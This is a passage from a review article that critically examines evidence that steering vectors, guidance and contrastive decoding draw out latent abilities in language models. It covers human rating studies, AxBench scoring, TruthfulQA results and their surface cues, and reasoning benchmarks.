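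MAUVE gave the opposite ranking. Contrastive search scored 0.78 to 0.85, below both contrastive decoding (0.91 to 0.93) and nucleus sampling (0.87 to 0.91). Su and Xu conclude that MAUVE does not accurately reflect human preferences. A narrower reading is that MAUVE easily separates looping text from readable text but is unreliable for ranking the better methods. It may also penalise a pattern that recurs across a set of texts but that nobody would notice in a single pair.

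The follow-up has its own weaknesses. Su co-invented contrastive search. Su and Xu also argue that it beats nucleus sampling, but they had no readers compare the two directly. They rely on the earlier crowd workers' votes, which were only about coherence.

Even so, the result makes contrastive decoding's win over nucleus sampling poor evidence that the contrast let GPT-2 XL produce something it otherwise could not. Readers preferred text that the model wrote without a weak model for contrast. Repetition may partly explain this preference, since one of the contrastive decoding examples that Su and Xu print ends by repeating the word "company" over and over.

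### Obedience to an amplified instruction

In 2023, Sanchez and colleagues used a human vote to test classifier-free guidance on GPT4All-J, an early open chatbot. They wrote 25 system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to a chatbot) and 46 user prompts, and drew 1,740 random combinations. For each combination, the chatbot wrote one answer without guidance and one with it, at a guidance scale chosen at random from 1 to 6.

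Their version of guidance used the model with its default system prompt as the baseline, instead of the model with no prompt. The default prompt told the chatbot to write "an appropriate response", and an edited prompt might ask for "a sad response" instead. Guidance then exaggerated the difference between the two, in this case the sadness.

Seventy-one volunteers cast 611 votes on which answer better followed the system prompt and which better followed the user's prompt. At a guidance scale of 3, the guided answer won 75 per cent of the votes on the system prompt and 52 per cent on the user's prompt. Relevance to the user's prompt dropped at scales of 4 and above. If the votes were spread evenly over the six scales, each percentage is based on about 100 votes and has a margin of error of 8 to 10 percentage points. With that margin, the preference on the system prompt is still clear, but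 the 52 per cent result is consistent with a small loss of relevance to the user's prompt.

In their abstract, Sanchez and colleagues describe this as a 75 per cent preference for the chatbot with guidance, but the volunteers were judging how well the responses followed the instruction that guidance had amplified. In the notation of exponential tilting, the score f was close to the promoted quantity t, so a gain at moderate guidance strength was to be expected.

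An answer can follow instructions more closely and still be less useful. In one published example, the system prompt calls for enthusiasm and the user asks what the Cambridge Analytica scandal was. The unguided answer ignores the request for enthusiasm but explains that a political consulting firm used Facebook data to influence the 2016 US presidential election. The guided answer, at a scale of 5, opens with "Oh my goodness! What a scandal!" and mentions neither Facebook nor the election. The volunteers were not asked which answer they preferred.

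The vote supports a modest form of the latent-capability explanation. The chatbot could write in the requested tone, but often did so only with guidance. This is useful to a developer who wants instructions followed, regardless of how guidance affects the rest of the answer.

### Emotional tone and clarity

For *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models*, Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues (2026) collected over 7,000 ratings from 190 people. They steered a version of Llama-3-8B towards six emotions. Each steering vector was the model's average activation on Reddit comments expressing one emotion minus its average on comments with other labels, and they added it at every layer. They used 19 prompts and eight steering strengths, from 0 (unsteered) to 0.35. For each prompt, ten people read the texts in random order and rated comprehensibility and the intensity of each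 of the six emotions from 0 to 7.

Between the lowest and highest steering strengths, average ratings of disgust rose from 0.75 to 4.86 and ratings of fear from 0.85 to 4.80. Ratings of anger and sadness rose less. Joy ratings started at 2.57, since the unsteered texts were already fairly cheerful, peaked at 4.63 and then fell to 3.83. Surprise ratings didn't respond to steering. Readers also noticed emotions other than the target, and texts steered towards anger, for example, seemed more disgusted and sadder.

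Comprehensibility is this study's closest measure of general quality, and steering didn't improve it. Diallo and colleagues report that steering strengths up to about 0.15 preserved clarity and that stronger steering made the texts progressively worse. Only the ratings of emotion rose, mainly for the target emotion but sometimes for related ones.

The study's best-known figure is an average correlation of 0.776 between human and model ratings. The results section shows that this figure concerns emotional intensity, which a separate classifier also scored, although the abstract presents it as agreement about quality. The correlation was 0.985 for disgust, 0.973 for fear, 0.971 for sadness, 0.813 for joy, 0.758 for anger and 0.157 for surprise. Each correlation is calculated from only eight pairs of averages, one for each steering strength. If both sets of averages rise with strength, they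 will correlate highly even if the classifier and the readers often disagree about individual texts.

Individual readers often disagreed with each other too. Diallo and colleagues measured this with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly. For the five emotions that responded to steering, it ranged from 0.24 to 0.43 for a single reader and from 0.71 to 0.87 for the average of ten. So the averages are fairly dependable, but one person's rating of one text is not.

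### A score that the unsteered model can hardly earn

Much recent work on steering vectors uses a scoring rule from Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*. The benchmark takes a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, and steers a model towards it while the model answers ordinary requests. An LLM judge gives each response 0, 1 or 2 for how well it incorporates the concept (c), how closely it relates to the request (r) and how fluent it is (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three,

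3 / (1/c + 1/r + 1/f),

or zero if any of them is zero.

The harmonic mean stops a method from winning by repeating the concept and ignoring everything else. It also gives 0 to a perfect answer that leaves the concept out. Suppose the request is for a soup recipe and the concept is dog training. A fluent, relevant recipe gets 2 for fluency, 2 for relevance and 0 for the concept, so it scores 0. An awkward, half-relevant recipe that mentions obedience classes gets 1 on all three and scores 1. The unsteered model isn't given the concept, so it can only include it by accident.

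*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues, 2026) reports that this happens rarely, with unsteered responses averaging 0.15 to 0.17 out of 2 across three models. The paper's method starts from the difference between the average activation for the target concept and the average over all concepts, then keeps only the directions in which the target concept varies more than the others do. This is meant to remove incidental features, such as topic or writing style, from the steering vector.

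In a human study, 23 people rated 296 responses from four steering methods and the unsteered model. The responses covered ten concepts, including fishing, dog training and islands. Raters didn't know which method had produced a response and never saw two responses to the same request. They rated fluency before seeing the request, then relevance to it, and only then learned the concept and rated its presence. The human raters and the LLM judge both gave the new method an average overall score of 1.01, and their scores put all five conditions in the same order.

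The separate ratings look quite different from the overall score. The new method's steered response did at least as well as the unsteered one on the concept for 97 per cent of requests. But the unsteered response was more fluent for 33 per cent of requests and more relevant for 41 per cent. Ties made up at least 35 per cent of comparisons on these two scales, so the steered response was more fluent for at most 32 per cent of requests and more relevant for at most 24 per cent. Xenos and colleagues acknowledge that their method does worse on both, and that the harmonic mean combines this trade-off into one number.

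The instructions for the concept question told raters to ignore whether the concept belonged in the response, and warned that someone might have deliberately pushed it into an unrelated answer. Xenos and colleagues explain that without such guidance, raters systematically mark down the out-of-place insertions that steering is designed to produce. This suggests that readers using their own standards would have liked the steered responses less.

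The ratings are also somewhat limited evidence. Of the 296 responses, 202 had only one rater, and when several people rated the same response, they gave it the same concept rating about 55 per cent of the time. The researchers also chose each steering method's strength by its score, which favours steering because the unsteered model has no strength to adjust. Wu and colleagues guard against this by choosing the strength on half of the requests and reporting the score on the other half.

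Other studies build the steered trait into the score even more directly. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) asks generic questions unrelated to the target trait. One of its targets is nonsense, meaning readable but factually wrong answers, so a higher success rate on that target means a worse assistant. The comparison in *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns* (2025) isn't blind, because an LLM judge sees which response is the original and which is steered, then rates how well the steered one matches the intended direction.

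Human checks of LLM judges can also leave the quality of the text untested. In *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026), a human annotator reviewed a sample of the judge's labels for whether the target concept was present, and agreed with 94 per cent of them. This is good evidence that the judge can detect the concept, but it doesn't show whether the steered text is any better.

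### Asking the model for the concept

The comparison is fairer if the unsteered model is told what the raters will look for. Wu and colleagues did this by putting an instruction to include the concept before each request. Prompting scored 0.894 on average, against 0.543 for the best steering method and 0.239 for a simple difference of average activations. Relevance fell steadily as steering strength increased, whichever method they used.

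Steering methods have improved since then. Jørgensen and Hansen (*Steering LLMs?*, 2026) selected better directions from sparse autoencoders, networks that split activations into many separate features. Their scores came close to those of LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning, although LoRA had scored below prompting in the original benchmark. The method of Xenos and colleagues raised Llama-3.1-8B's score from 0.16 to 0.78, but a one-line prompt asking for the concept raised it to 0.97.

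Steering can sometimes express a trait more strongly than a short instruction does. When Xenos and colleagues steered Gemma-2-9B towards basic emotions, their method scored 89.4 out of 100 for emotional intensity, compared with 76.7 for prompting. Both had to meet minimum standards for fluency and relevance. However, an LLM judge gave these scores, and the human study did not include prompting, so we don't know whether readers would see the same difference.

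## Accuracy tests on questions with known answers

An accuracy test scores outputs against an answer key instead of a reader's judgment, so tone and taste cannot affect the score directly. Other flaws in the test still can. For example, a program may fail to find the final answer in a rambling reply, or the wrong options in a multiple-choice test may look different from the right ones, so that a model could choose correctly without knowing the answer.

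### Guidance on nine benchmarks

In 2023, Sanchez and colleagues tested fifteen models from the GPT-2, Pythia and LLaMA families on nine standard tests, using classifier-free guidance at a scale of 1.5. The table gives the percentage accuracy of the smallest and largest LLaMA models without and with guidance.

| Test | Task | LLaMA-7B | LLaMA-65B |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | Predict the last word of a passage | 73.6 → 81.3 | 79.1 → 84.0 |
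| SciQ | Science exam questions | 66.3 → 75.4 | 95.1 → 96.6 |
| ARC-Easy | School science questions | 52.5 → 58.9 | 79.7 → 84.2 |
| ARC-Challenge | Harder school science questions | 41.5 → 43.9 | 55.6 → 59.0 |
| HellaSwag | Pick the most plausible continuation | 73.0 → 76.9 | 84.1 → 86.3 |
| PIQA | Everyday physical tasks | 77.4 → 79.8 | 82.3 → 82.6 |
| BoolQ | Yes-or-no questions about a passage | 73.1 → 71.8 | 84.8 → 83.0 |
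| WinoGrande | Pick which of two nouns fits a sentence | 67.1 → 65.5 | 77.4 → 76.1 |
| TriviaQA | Trivia from memory | 56.0 → 52.7 | 73.3 → 71.8 |

LAMBADA is well suited to guidance. Its designers chose passages whose last word people can guess from the whole passage but not from the final sentence alone. For the prediction without the prompt, Sanchez and colleagues keep only the prompt's last token, so guidance promotes words that the rest of the passage makes more likely, which almost by definition include LAMBADA's right answers.

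This gain probably reflects a modest latent capability. The model could already use the passage to identify the right word, but it gave too much probability to words that are common everywhere. Reduced variety is a poor explanation because the test checks only whether the model's most probable continuation is the right word, so token-level sharpening can't raise the score.

Sanchez and colleagues describe the gains as consistent except on ARC-Challenge and WinoGrande, and say they don't know why these two differ. Accuracy on WinoGrande fell for all fifteen models. All four LLaMA models also lost accuracy on BoolQ and TriviaQA, which they don't list as exceptions. Averaged over the nine tests, guidance added 2.9 points for the smallest LLaMA model and 1.4 for the largest.

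### Is guidance worth a model twice the size?

Guidance runs the model twice for each token, which takes about as much computation as running an unsteered model with twice the parameters once. Sanchez and colleagues conclude that the guided model and the larger unsteered one generally perform equally well. For each test, they fitted one curve of accuracy against computation to the guided models and another to the unsteered ones, then used analysis of covariance to test whether the curves differed. At a significance threshold of 0.01, they found no difference on five tests. The guided models did better on LAMBADA and SciQ, and the unsteered models did better on WinoGrande and TriviaQA.

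Failing to find a difference is weak evidence that none exists, especially with only fifteen models per curve, from three families of uneven quality. The strict threshold also makes a finding of no difference more likely. The p-values for HellaSwag and PIQA were 0.012 and 0.030, so at the more usual threshold of 0.05 only three tests would show no significant difference. The guided curve also uses the best guidance scale for each model, while the unsteered models have no such setting to choose.

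The published scores show that guidance does not generally make a model as good as one twice its size. In four pairs of models, the larger has about twice the parameters of the smaller: GPT-2 Large and XL, Pythia 1.4B and 2.8B, LLaMA 7B and 13B, and LLaMA 30B and 65B. Across nine tests on each pair, the smaller model with guidance at 1.5 beats the larger model without it in 12 of 36 comparisons, ties in one and loses in 23. It wins on LAMBADA in every pair and loses on WinoGrande and TriviaQA in every pair.

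### Readable answers and better reasoning

Sanchez and colleagues also tested guidance on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, using two chatbots that wrote out their reasoning before answering. Mild guidance raised accuracy, but it also raised the share of replies in which the scoring program could find an answer. With strong guidance, the program could still find answers, but accuracy fell.

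Part of the gain was therefore a matter of format. Suppose a program can read 80 per cent of a model's replies, and half of those are right, for an accuracy of 40 per cent. If the readable share rises to 90 per cent, accuracy rises to 45 per cent without any better mathematics. (On programming problems, guidance slightly raised the success rate of single attempts but often not that of a hundred attempts.)

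Contrastive decoding can improve accuracy on questions with known answers. *Contrastive Decoding Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models* (O'Brien and Lewis, 2023) tests a milder version of the method, which keeps the plausibility constraint but tilts the strong model's probabilities with a finite β instead of an infinite one. With β = 0.5 and a 1.5-billion-parameter weak model, GSM8K accuracy rose from 51.0 to 56.8 per cent when the strong model was LLaMA-65B, and from 35.3 to 43.1 per cent when it was LLaMA-30B. In a separate set of sampled answers, accuracy rose from 44.6 to 51.1 per cent, while the share of readable answers barely changed (95.2 to 95.6 per cent) and the answers stayed about the same length.

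Reduced variety doesn't explain much of this either. The 51.0 and 35.3 per cent baselines already used greedy decoding. O'Brien and Lewis also drew 20 answers per problem and took the most common one, which cancels out many random mistakes. Contrastive decoding still raised LLaMA-65B's score from 68.0 to 74.0 per cent. The plausibility constraint without the contrast improved single sampled answers but gave no benefit when the most common of many answers was used.

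Using a fully trained 7-billion-parameter model as the weak model lowered the GSM8K score to 49.9 per cent, but using the same model a tenth of the way through its training raised it to 57.0 per cent. O'Brien and Lewis infer that the contrast emphasises behaviour that models learn late in training, which fits the latent-capability explanation well. The benefit disappeared when the model answered without writing out its reasoning, and the method changed little on the much harder problems of the MATH benchmark. With a stronger contrast (β = 1), LLaMA-65B scored 44.6 per cent on GSM8K, below its score with greedy decoding.

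It is less clear which mistakes the contrast prevents. O'Brien and Lewis sorted the errors on 100 problems by hand and found more arithmetic errors with the contrast, but fewer missing steps and misunderstandings. The total was 54 errors without the contrast and 52 with it, too small a difference to support a firm conclusion.

On factual recall, contrastive decoding did slightly worse than greedy decoding, scoring 69.9 per cent on TriviaQA compared with 72.2 per cent. O'Brien and Lewis read 100 rejected answers from each method and found that about half were correct but missing from the answer key. Correcting for this raised the estimates to 83.7 per cent for contrastive decoding and 85.8 per cent for greedy decoding, a similar gap. Guidance also lowered LLaMA's TriviaQA scores, so neither method seems to help a model recall facts it would otherwise miss.

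### Inference-Time Intervention, step by step

Li and colleagues designed Inference-Time Intervention to make a model write what its activations suggest is true. They tested it mainly on *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), a benchmark of 817 questions, such as what happens if you smash a mirror, that invite popular misconceptions. Each question comes with several true and several false reference answers.

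The method acts on attention heads, the parts of each layer that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. Li and colleagues gave LLaMA-7B 5,918 pairs, each a question followed by one of its reference answers, and recorded the output of every head at the last token. For each head, they used four fifths of the pairs to train a probe, a simple classifier that tells true answers from false ones from that head's output. On the remaining fifth, the probes for many heads did no better than chance, while the best was right 83.3 per cent of the time.

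Li and colleagues then kept the 48 heads with the most accurate probes. For each one, they subtracted the average output on false answers from the average output on true answers and rescaled the result to a length of 1. This gave a direction, θ. They also measured σ, the standard deviation of the head's outputs along θ. Each time the model produces a token, the method adds

α · σ · θ

to the head's output, where α is the steering strength. The factor σ adapts the push to each head, so an α of 15 moves every chosen head by fifteen times its own usual spread.

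The probe's weights, which separate true answers from false ones, offer another possible direction. Steering along them worked less well than steering along the difference of averages. Li and colleagues suggest that the direction most strongly correlated with truth may not be the one that causes truthful writing.

The method became well known for a reported 40-point gap between the accuracy of its probes and that of LLaMA-7B's own answers, but the two figures come from different tasks. A probe classifies a finished answer as true or false, and labelling every answer "false" would be right about 56 per cent of the time, because false reference answers outnumber true ones. The model has to write its own answer to a question designed to draw out a false one. Li and colleagues also seem to have split the data by answer rather than by question when they trained these probes. If so, a probe could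 have been trained on other answers to the questions it was tested on.

### More truthful, and sometimes less informative

For the main results, Li and colleagues used greedy decoding and tested the model on questions they had not used to find the directions. They used two fine-tuned versions of GPT-3 to classify whether each answer was true and whether it was informative. Checking informativeness matters because "I have no comment" counts as true. The main score is the share of true answers multiplied by the share of informative ones.

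Alpaca, a version of LLaMA-7B trained to follow instructions, improved from 32.5 to 65.1 per cent on the combined score for truthfulness and informativeness, which is labelled truthfulness in the paper's abstract. Its score for truthfulness alone rose from 32.7 to 66.6 per cent. The combined score stayed close to this, so almost all of Alpaca's answers remained informative.

Vicuna, another fine-tuned LLaMA, lost more informativeness as it became more truthful. Its truthfulness rose from 55.6 to 88.6 per cent, but its combined score rose only from 51.5 to 74.0 per cent, which implies that informativeness fell from about 93 to 84 per cent. When Li and colleagues increased the steering strength α on LLaMA-7B, the combined score rose and then fell, and at high strengths the model increasingly answered "I have no comment".

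On LLaMA-7B, steering did less well than the simpler method of putting example questions and answers in the prompt. When Li and colleagues allowed each method to use 5 per cent of the questions, steering raised the combined score from 30.5 to 43.5 per cent, while the examples raised it to 49.5 per cent. Using both gave 51.4 per cent. So the model could already give many of these truthful answers when the prompt showed what kind of answer was wanted.

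Bias in the automated judges could have made steered answers score higher. Lin, Hilton and Evans had found that their truth judge agreed with human labels on 90 to 96 per cent of answers from models it had not seen in training. Li and colleagues also had people rate LLaMA-7B's answers without knowing whether the model had been steered. They report, without giving figures, that the judges slightly overestimated truthfulness and underestimated informativeness, but that they saw no sign of bias towards steered answers.

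The answers printed in the paper include clear improvements. When asked about a smashed mirror, the unsteered model predicts seven years of bad luck, and the steered one says that the pieces will break. Among the 22 questions on superstitions, steering changed eight answers from false to true and none from true to false.

Other corrections are doubtful. When asked which cities get more rain than Seattle, the unsteered model named New York, with 48 inches a year, and Miami, with 60. The steered model gave only Seattle's rainfall. Li and colleagues list this as a change from false to true, although the reference answer names Miami. They list another steered answer the same way, although its claim that London and New York have similar winters contradicts the reference answer.

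### Transfer to other questions

If steering brings out knowledge in general, it should also help on questions unlike those in TruthfulQA. Li and colleagues tested this by using the same directions and strength on three other datasets. LLaMA-7B's accuracy rose from 46.6 to 51.3 per cent on Natural Questions, which collects real Google searches. It also rose from 89.6 to 91.1 per cent on TriviaQA and from 35.7 to 40.2 per cent on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects.

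The first two gains are hard to interpret. Li and colleagues paired each correct answer with a plausible false one written by GPT-4 and checked which one the model assigned the higher probability, so the model did not write any answers itself. Random guessing would score 50 per cent, so steering moved the model from slightly below chance to slightly above it on Natural Questions. The false answers may also share features of GPT-4's style, and an intervention that makes this style less likely would raise the score without helping the model recall any facts. *Steering When Necessary* (2025) reports that directions from TruthfulQA also help Llama-2-7B-Chat on Natural Questions and TriviaQA, but those tests were also multiple choice.

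### Directions from outside the benchmark

Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, also steered models on TruthfulQA, but without using the benchmark's answers to find the directions. Their most successful method runs the same input through the model twice, once with an instruction to answer truthfully and once with an instruction to answer untruthfully. It then adds the difference between the two sets of activations, layer by layer, while the model processes the original question.

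"Representation Engineering" tested steering on MC1, a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA with one correct answer per question. The model sees each answer separately, and a question counts as correct if the model gives the true answer the highest probability. Steering raised the score of the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2-Chat from 31.0 to 47.9 per cent and that of the 13-billion-parameter version from 35.9 to 54.0 per cent, but took more than three times the usual computation. A fixed steering vector, taken from a general set of instructions, raised the scores only to 34.1 and 42.4 per cent.

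Reading the activations gave higher scores than steering for the 7-billion-parameter model. Zou and colleagues found a truthfulness direction from small sets of other questions and chose the answer whose activations lay furthest along it. This method scored 55 to 59 per cent with the 7-billion-parameter model and up to 69.8 per cent with the 70-billion-parameter one.

They conclude that the low ordinary scores come largely from dishonesty, meaning that the model has an internal concept of truth but answers against it. Their own comparison suggests that much of the gap may instead come from how MC1 turns probabilities into a score. When they asked the 70-billion-parameter model how truthful each answer was, its score rose from 29.9 to 59.2 per cent without any steering. A model can assign a high probability to the wording of a misconception and still label it false when asked. For the 7-billion-parameter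 model, however, asking directly gave only 32.2 per cent, far below the steered result, so asking doesn't account for all of the improvement.

### Passing TruthfulQA without seeing the questions

In January 2025, Alex Turner (TurnTrout, 2025) reported in *Gaming TruthfulQA* that a simple decision tree could in theory score 79.6 per cent on multiple-choice TruthfulQA without seeing the questions. The tree uses two rules. One discards any option that implies another, because only one option can be correct. The other keeps only the odd one out. The tree applies whichever rule leaves fewer options and guesses at random among them. For example, if four options describe harm from looking at your reflection in a lake and the other is that nothing happens, a test-taker can pick the odd one out without reading the question.

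The 79.6 per cent is an estimate from 256 questions that Turner examined by hand, and is probably a slight overestimate. When a language model applied the rules instead, the score was 66.6 per cent. Random guessing would score about 22 per cent.

The benchmark's creators responded with a revised version that pairs one correct answer with one incorrect answer, so there is no odd one out. They found that models did about as well on it or better, and concluded that models had probably not been using the trick much. Some steering research has since switched to the revised version, including *DISCO* (2025).

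The revision fixed the odd-one-out problem but left others. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model to pick the correct option from the options alone. It reached 83 per cent on held-out questions from the revised TruthfulQA, where guessing gives 50 per cent. The same approach scored 39 per cent on MMLU, where guessing gives 25 per cent. Steered LLaMA-7B had scored 40.2 per cent on MMLU. It may not have used cues in the options, but that score alone can't rule them out.

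The cues can be obvious. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, trained a classifier on six surface features of each answer, including its length, its hedging and the number of negations. Without seeing the questions, it separated true from false answers in the revised TruthfulQA with 68.9 per cent accuracy. Negation accounted for most of its predictive power. According to the paper's project page, 25 per cent of the true answers open with a negation, against 6 per cent of the false ones. Part of this difference is to be expected, since "no" is often the right reply to a question based on a myth.

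### What the cues undermine

The decision tree casts doubt on scores from tests that show the model all the options at once. It does not apply directly to the MC1 scores of Li and colleagues or of Zou and colleagues, because their models never saw the options together and so couldn't pick the odd one out. But surface cues can still affect those scores. If steering makes "No" or "There is no" a more probable opening, true answers will rise in the ranking whether or not the model has recalled anything.

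A further problem with Inference-Time Intervention is that it derives its directions from the benchmark's own answers, so a probe that learns to detect negation and hedging will look as though it detects truth. To check for this, Namjoo and colleagues trained classifiers on model activations from TruthfulQA answers and tested them on 131 new pairs with the usual cues reversed, so that the false answers had the negations, hedges and extra length, while the true ones were short positive statements.

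On the reversed pairs, the classifier using activations from Llama-3.2-3B chose the true answer only 26.7 per cent of the time, well below chance, compared with 63.4 per cent on ordinary factual questions. Namjoo and colleagues then removed the pairs with the most cues from the training set, leaving 476 of 790, and the score on the reversed pairs rose to 45.0 per cent. Scores improved significantly for five of the nine models they tested. A few models had scored fairly well even before the removal, so activations can hold information beyond style.

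Namjoo and colleagues' result makes the 83.3 per cent probe accuracy, and therefore the 40-point gap, much weaker evidence of hidden knowledge, although they did not test Li and colleagues' attention heads or steer a model. A more direct test would change the labels on the answers, find the directions again and see whether steering still helps.

The generated answers are better evidence than the multiple-choice scores. With no options to compare, a model can't score by elimination, and the mirror example shows that steering can replace a myth with a sensible reply. It is still unclear how much of the gain comes from a general habit of denying and hedging. That habit would raise scores on TruthfulQA, where most questions invite a myth, but lower them on questions whose surprising answer is true. Zou and colleagues find their directions without the cue-laden answers but test by ranking fixed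 options. Li and colleagues score generated answers but take their directions from the benchmark, so neither study avoids both problems.

### Results on newer models

*The Truth Stays in the Family* (2026) reran Inference-Time Intervention on Llama-2-7B-Chat, with GPT-5.1 scoring the generated answers, and found a much smaller effect than the original study. Truthfulness rose from 56.4 to 57.6 per cent and informativeness from 25.6 to 27.8 per cent. The model and the judge both changed between the studies, so we can't tell which accounts for the smaller effect. Llama-2-7B-Chat's post-training may already have brought out much of what steering brought out in Alpaca.

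Some newer papers report larger gains. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026) describes a method that raised Llama-3-8B's combined score for truth and informativeness by about 17 per cent, with informativeness above 96 per cent. In *Beyond Forgetting* (2026), a truth direction added 12.7 points to Mistral-7B's score on generated answers, while a random direction added 0.8. However, that score measures how many words and phrases an answer shares with the reference answers, so an answer could score higher simply by using their typical wording.

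Methods that change the output probabilities have had mixed results. *Quantized but Deceptive?* (2025) tested DoLa, a form of contrastive decoding that uses a model's own earlier layers as the weak model. DoLa improved Llama-2-13B-Chat's multiple-choice scores on TruthfulQA but slightly lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score on MC1.

*A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) found that a method called TRACE-LD lowered Llama-3-8B's scores on TruthfulQA, TriviaQA and the hallucination benchmark HaluEval by 1.4 to 5.8 points. On Qwen2.5-7B, the method raised the TruthfulQA score by 3.9 points and slightly lowered the other two. Having Llama-3-8B reason in writing before it answered raised its scores by 5.6 to 19.4 points.

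The same study shows how much a score for generated answers can depend on the judge. When LLM judges compared TRACE-LD with greedy decoding, Llama-70B put it one point ahead and Qwen-235B put it 21 points behind. With a different prompt, Llama-70B put it three points behind.

Chandak and colleagues recommend giving the judge the correct answer and asking only whether the model's answer matches it. On MATH problems, where a program can check the answers, they measured how well each grading method agreed with the program, correcting for chance so that 1 is perfect agreement. A 1.7-billion-parameter judge given the correct answers scored 0.97, while the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3 judging without them scored 0.72. Multiple-choice scoring of the same problems scored 0.26, mostly because models picked the right option for problems they couldn't solve without the options.

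## Experiments that test whether the ability was already in the model

A rise in accuracy doesn't show whether steering added an ability or drew out one the model already had. *Activation Addition* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) suggested that models can often do more than anyone knows how to get them to do, and called the difference an elicitation overhang. Its main evidence was that prompting a model to think step by step raises its scores on many benchmarks. The prompt contains no information about the problems, so the model must already have been able to score higher.

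Turner and colleagues also gave a reason why prompts might not be enough. In their thought experiment, a model is trained to imitate eloquent poets and awkward mathematicians. It may contain the machinery for both eloquence and mathematics, but an accurate imitator gives eloquent mathematics a low probability after any prompt, because nobody in its training data wrote that way. Adding a vector to the activations might switch on both at once. Their experiments tested vectors, such as the difference between the activations for "Love" and "Hate", on topic, sentiment and toxicity, but did not examine reasoning.

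Earlier researchers doubted that steering could teach a model a new skill, and later researchers have based a test on that doubt. Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training reinforces whatever led to right answers, greatly improves mathematical reasoning. If a far weaker intervention on the base model (the model before that training) produces the same improvement, then the base model probably had most of the ability already.

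### Training a vector while the weights stay frozen

Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025), in *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, added one vector at the end of every layer and trained only those vectors. The model attempted each problem several times, and training rewarded attempts that ended with the correct answer in a box, adjusting the vectors to make such attempts more likely. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, this meant training about 131,000 numbers. The model adds the same vectors at every token of every problem, so they can't hold the solution to any particular problem.

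The table gives accuracy for the base model, the trained vectors and full fine-tuning, in that order. Each score is an average over eight sampled answers per problem.

| Training data → test | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K → GSM8K | 0.6 / 73.8 / 78.9 | 29.3 / 79.9 / 86.5 | 1.1 / 70.4 / 76.5 | 66.0 / 87.2 / 87.2 |
| GSM8K → MATH | 1.5 / 48.7 / 40.8 | 28.7 / 61.8 / 66.0 | 0.8 / 22.8 / 16.9 | 32.5 / 48.5 / 46.7 |
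| MATH → MATH | 1.5 / 51.4 / 44.5 | 28.7 / 65.3 / 70.4 | 0.8 / 22.1 / 27.4 | 32.5 / 50.8 / 52.4 |
| MATH → GSM8K | 0.6 / 69.6 / 68.6 | 29.3 / 76.4 / 82.6 | 1.1 / 45.2 / 52.1 | 66.0 / 84.0 / 85.0 |

The vectors beat full fine-tuning in five of the sixteen settings, tie in one and trail by less than two points in two. They trail by 4 to 7 points in the other eight, so saying that they match full fine-tuning is a little generous. But they recover about 80 per cent or more of its improvement in every setting, which is a lot for such a small change to the model.

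On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, steering vectors trail full fine-tuning in all four settings, while LoRA, a lighter form of fine-tuning, comes within two points of it. Sinii and colleagues attribute this to LoRA's finer control. LoRA's adjustment depends on the input, while a fixed vector applies the same adjustment everywhere.

The near-zero starting scores may understate the base models' ability, because the grading program accepted only boxed answers. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2026) tested two of the same models on GSM8K with greedy decoding and a language model as the grader. Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 51.9 per cent instead of 0.6, and Llama-3.1-8B scored 45.6 instead of 1.1. The comparison is rough because the prompts differed, but most of Qwen's rise from 0.6 to 73.8 with steering vectors probably came from presenting answers properly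 and sampling less erratically. From a baseline of 51.9, the vectors would still add about 22 points, compared with 27 for full fine-tuning.

Sinii and colleagues conclude that the reasoning skills were already in the base models, based on their stated working assumption that a vector can only amplify features the network already has. The assumption is plausible, but their experiment doesn't test it. Adding a constant vector can change which features combine in later layers, as well as how strongly each one activates. A vector trained on thousands of problems also carries information the base model lacked about which of its behaviors earn a reward.

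### How much comes from the first word

One of those habits is very simple. In a follow-up paper, *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) trained a vector at one layer at a time and averaged accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks. The table gives the main scores, which all come from sampling at temperature 1 except the greedy ones.

| | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
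|---|---|---|
| Unsteered, sampling | 14.3 | 11.7 |
| Unsteered, greedy decoding | 24.8 | 21.5 |
| Vectors at all layers | 42.9 | 25.8 |
| Full fine-tuning | 43.8 | 26.4 |

Adding a vector at only the last layer raised Qwen's score to 29.4, about half of the improvement from full fine-tuning. Such a vector acts directly on the logits, and this one favoured the token "To" most, almost entirely as the first word of the answer. Sinii and colleagues then removed the vector and put "To" at the end of each prompt, so that the model had to continue from there. Accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the last-layer vector's gain. An answer that starts with "To" probably goes on to explain how to solve the problem instead of giving a number immediately.

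Starting with "To" raised the score as much under greedy decoding as under sampling. Combining the two should therefore bring the untrained model to about 35, closing roughly 70 per cent of the gap between its sampled score and the fully tuned model's score. The tuned model might also gain from greedy decoding, which would widen the gap again. For Llama, where the favoured opening was "Step" and its effect was weaker, greedy decoding alone closes about two thirds of the gap.

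So a good part of the improvement is elicitation, since the model could already solve many of these problems when its output started properly and stayed on track. Less varied output also contributes. Under sampling, no single-layer vector did as well as vectors at all layers, but under greedy decoding several did. Sinii and colleagues infer that a single vector alone can't reduce the entropy enough.

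The opening word explains only part of the improvement. The best single vector for Qwen, at a middle layer, scored 40.1 with sampling, well above the score for "To". What the middle-layer vectors do is less clear.

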